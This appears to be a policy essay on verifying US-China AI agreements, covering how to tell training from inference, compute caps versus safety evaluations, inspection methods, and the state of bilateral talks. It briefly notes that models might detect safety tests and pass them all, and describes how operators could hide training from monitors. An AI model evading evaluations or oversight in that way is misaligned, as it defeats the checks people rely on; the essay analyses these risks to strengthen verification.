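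If a verifier reruns a computation and the result matches the recorded output, the match shows that a certain program turned a given input into that output. It doesn't show whether the program was training or inference, because a training step also gives the same result when repeated. If the verifier can read the program, it can look for signs of training, but the operator may have disguised them. Rice's theorem implies that no general method can correctly sort every possible program by what it does, so the verifier has to restrict which programs it accepts or tolerate some mistakes.

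The AI Futures Project proposes a list of approved weights and inference programs. Checking whether a program is on the list is easy, but someone has to approve each entry, and companies often change their inference software. A replay machine that the verifier trusts would also handle trade secrets and users' private conversations. If the prover runs the replay instead, those stay private, but the verifier can no longer read the program and needs some property of inference that it can observe from outside.

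Reuter and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, propose such a property. The operator first commits to a fixed set of weights and code. After that, the operator must be able to reproduce every output from those files and a small input, with little computing:

output = program(fixed files, input), where the input, the output and the number of operations each stay below a limit.

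A conversation fits easily, since even a million-token prompt takes up only about 2 megabytes. Training a model on a trillion tokens involves a million times as much input and, by the usual approximations, about three million times as many operations as reading that prompt. Splitting the training into small steps doesn't help, because each step starts from the result of the last one. For one of the largest open models, that result, made up of the weights and other numbers that training carries forward, comes to perhaps 10 to 20 terabytes, at least five million times the size of the prompt.

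Reuter and colleagues argue that inference naturally has this property and that frontier training can't, even with an algorithm designed specifically to pass. The verifier wouldn't need to see the program or the conversations. If the argument holds, this looks like the best available answer to the classification problem. However, it concerns frontier training, and small amounts of fine-tuning can also change what a model does. It also doesn't establish whether the fixed model was safe to run.

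*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* argues that inference-only checks would be sure to slow training substantially only if they met at least one of three standards: accounting for more than 95 per cent of the computation, wiping memory every few minutes, or repeating outputs so thoroughly that less than 0.01 per cent of the channel's capacity is left for hidden messages. According to the essay, no known prototype met any of them.

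Inference can also contribute to training elsewhere. In reinforcement learning, generating the attempts a model learns from can take most of the computing. A state could generate these attempts openly on monitored chips and send the text to a hidden site. They would be less useful because they would come from an approved, older model, but distillation also trains one model on another's outputs.

### Turning goals into claims that inspectors can check

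*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) starts from past cooperation between the two countries and examines how the aims of AI governance can become concrete, checkable claims. The Safe AI Forum, which works on international cooperation on AI safety, published the paper on 24 November. Researchers in both countries would have to accept whatever verification method their governments chose.

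Shih and colleagues discuss three complementary approaches, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Judging by their names, these rely roughly on people with access, cryptographic evidence and monitored hardware, respectively. For a rule on training compute, inspectors could visit the site, a proof could tie the total to the recorded run, and monitoring taps could help to show that the machines did nothing else. Shih and colleagues stress that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that governments and companies would have to help test them.

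Starting with the claim to be verified seems right. No device can check a goal such as "prevent AI from helping terrorists", so the goal has to be translated into a claim that a device can check, such as "this model scored below 20 per cent on test b". Validity depends entirely on that translation, and American and Chinese officials would have to agree on it before they could argue about chips.

### The proposals side by side

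| Proposal | Is the record authentic? | Did the event happen? | Is anything missing? | How uncertain is the quantity? | Does it measure what matters? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six layers (*Verifying International Agreements on AI*) | Yes, once chips, taps and sensors resist tampering | Repeated work, network records and staff testimony | Accounts of known chips, intelligence on hidden ones | Wide margins for power readings | A separate analysis has to show it |
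| Locating chips (*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*) | Inspectors see the chips, or chips sign their location | Direct count | Smuggled chips and chips sold earlier | Small, once the parties define an AI chip | Shows only who could train |
| Ruling out large runs (same source) | Signed logs | Repeats of a sample | Unexplained chip-hours, small linked sites | Depends on what counts as one run | Compute stands in for danger |
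| Certifying evaluations (same source) | Signed score | Secure hardware ran the test | Unreported tests and other models | Sampling error and vague definitions | Only if the test is valid |
| Neutral data centre (Harack and colleagues) | Hashes, perhaps with two roots of trust | Tests on the committed data | Mutual inspection and intelligence | States choose the certainty they need | Meta-evaluations check a test's purpose, not its predictions |
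| FlexHEG | The guard's key and its enclosure | Memory matches the declared work | Chips without a guard | Counts still need calibration | Depends on the rule in the guard |
| Plan A, pause | Records of network traffic | Replay | About 1.5 per cent of chips, by the plan's estimate | Unknown slowdown of hidden training | Shows that training stopped, not that approved models are safe |
| Plan A, rising ceiling | The same, plus open research | The same | The same | Errors in capability scores | Needs valid tests at every new level |
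| Three approaches (Shih and colleagues) | Mainly proofs and monitored hardware | All three approaches | Mainly oversight and monitored hardware | Depends on the claim | Depends on how the goal became a claim |

### A cap on compute, or a test of each model?

The entries in the table's last column vary more with the type of rule than with the type of technology. A verifier can check the rule "no training above X operations" by counting operations, without judging whether the model is dangerous. Negotiators have to judge how many operations would make a model dangerous when they choose X, and again each time algorithms improve. The rule "only models shown to be safe" doesn't require that judgment, but every approval depends on whether the tests were valid for that model.

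The two rules also fail differently. Suppose 20 dangerous models come up for approval, and the tests wrongly clear each with a probability of 5 per cent. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64 per cent.

A cap can fail because its threshold, X, is set wrong. If X is too high, all 20 models may be legal, and if it is too low, the rule also blocks harmless models. The tests can also fail for all 20 models at once if every model can detect them.

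Supporters of caps and pauses start from the fact that nobody can measure safety well yet. MIRI writes that AI capabilities are still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them, and that evaluations might catch up if an agreement slowed progress. An article in War on the Rocks says limits on training compute are the most straightforward to verify, because data centres and their power supplies are visible. A cap can also gain time even when its exact value is hard to defend, just as a speed limit of 50 saves lives even if nobody has proved that 55 is too fast.

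The treaty on superintelligence drafted by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) goes further. A coalition led by the United States and China would restrict both the scale of training and dangerous research, while people could keep using today's safe applications. Limits on research again require judgements about purpose, and in the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher acknowledges that it is hard to distinguish harmless from dangerous AI work. Leaving research unrestricted is also risky. A commenter under the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that researchers who can still communicate freely may find an algorithm that makes modest hardware dangerous, however well inspectors guard the large data centres.

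A complete pause sets the permitted amount of new training at zero, which seems to avoid the choice of X, but the parties would still have to decide when to end the pause. Unless they ended it by default, they would then need evidence that the next models were safe. The AI Futures Project calls a long pause Plan S. Its members prefer Plan A because they expect a pause to collapse within about a decade, possibly into a worse race, and because a long pause would give a hidden project more time to succeed. One member has said that Plan S might be better. The disagreement is mostly about how long treaties last and how hard it is to make AI safe, and neither can be determined from a training record.

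The argument for evaluations is that they test directly for dangerous capabilities. A compute cap would allow a small model that can design a pathogen and block a large one that only predicts the weather. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* favours an agreement under which both countries learn which developments are dangerous and then stop those. Such an agreement would adapt to surprises, which a fixed compute cap can't do.

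The UN Scientific Advisory Board counts compliance with safety evaluations among the things that states could verify now or soon. Compliance here means that a developer ran the required test, which doesn't prove that the model is safe. An agreement that treated compliance as proof of safety could certify dangerous models as safe.

A failed safety test is usually stronger evidence than a passed one. An agreement could therefore block a model below the cap if it fails a test, but not exempt a model above it for passing. This rule would catch some small dangerous models without relying on tests to clear large ones. It would also block some harmless large models, and developers would have less reason to draw out their models' full abilities, so inspectors would have to run some of the tests themselves.

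### What the two governments have agreed, and what they could use now

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* traces the planned US-China AI dialogue to Donald Trump and Xi Jinping's May 2026 summit in Beijing, and warns that disputes over access and verification could easily damage it. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that during Xi's state visit to Washington in September, the two countries agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

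ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments on their AI dialogue. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using Trump's preferred term for AI in general, and the Chinese State Council calls it the AI dialogue. Neither passage mentions training limits, inspections or verification. It is unclear whether the dialogue's November round took place. Their best-known earlier commitment on AI, from November 2024, concerns its use in nuclear command and control, as *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) notes.

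Everything beyond that is a proposal. Before the September meeting, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, urged the two countries to use it to gain time for AI safety and suggested a joint presidential statement afterwards. In July, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. Amodo builds such tools, so it has a commercial interest in the request.

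If governments wanted to verify something next month, their best options would be the least technical. Inspectors could visit declared data centres, count chips and install cameras, which MIRI says states could do almost immediately. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start soon, and intelligence agencies are already at work. Scher and Thiergart point out that more physical access can often replace missing technology. Developers could also begin to sign and log their training records now, since missing records will be hard to create later.

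The two states could use these methods to verify a register of large data centres, and perhaps to detect a very large undeclared run. They could not yet verify a tight cap on training if one side were determined to cheat. A smaller first step would be a joint pilot at one data centre, where the two states would use a harmless model that both may examine and invite engineers from both sides to try to cheat.
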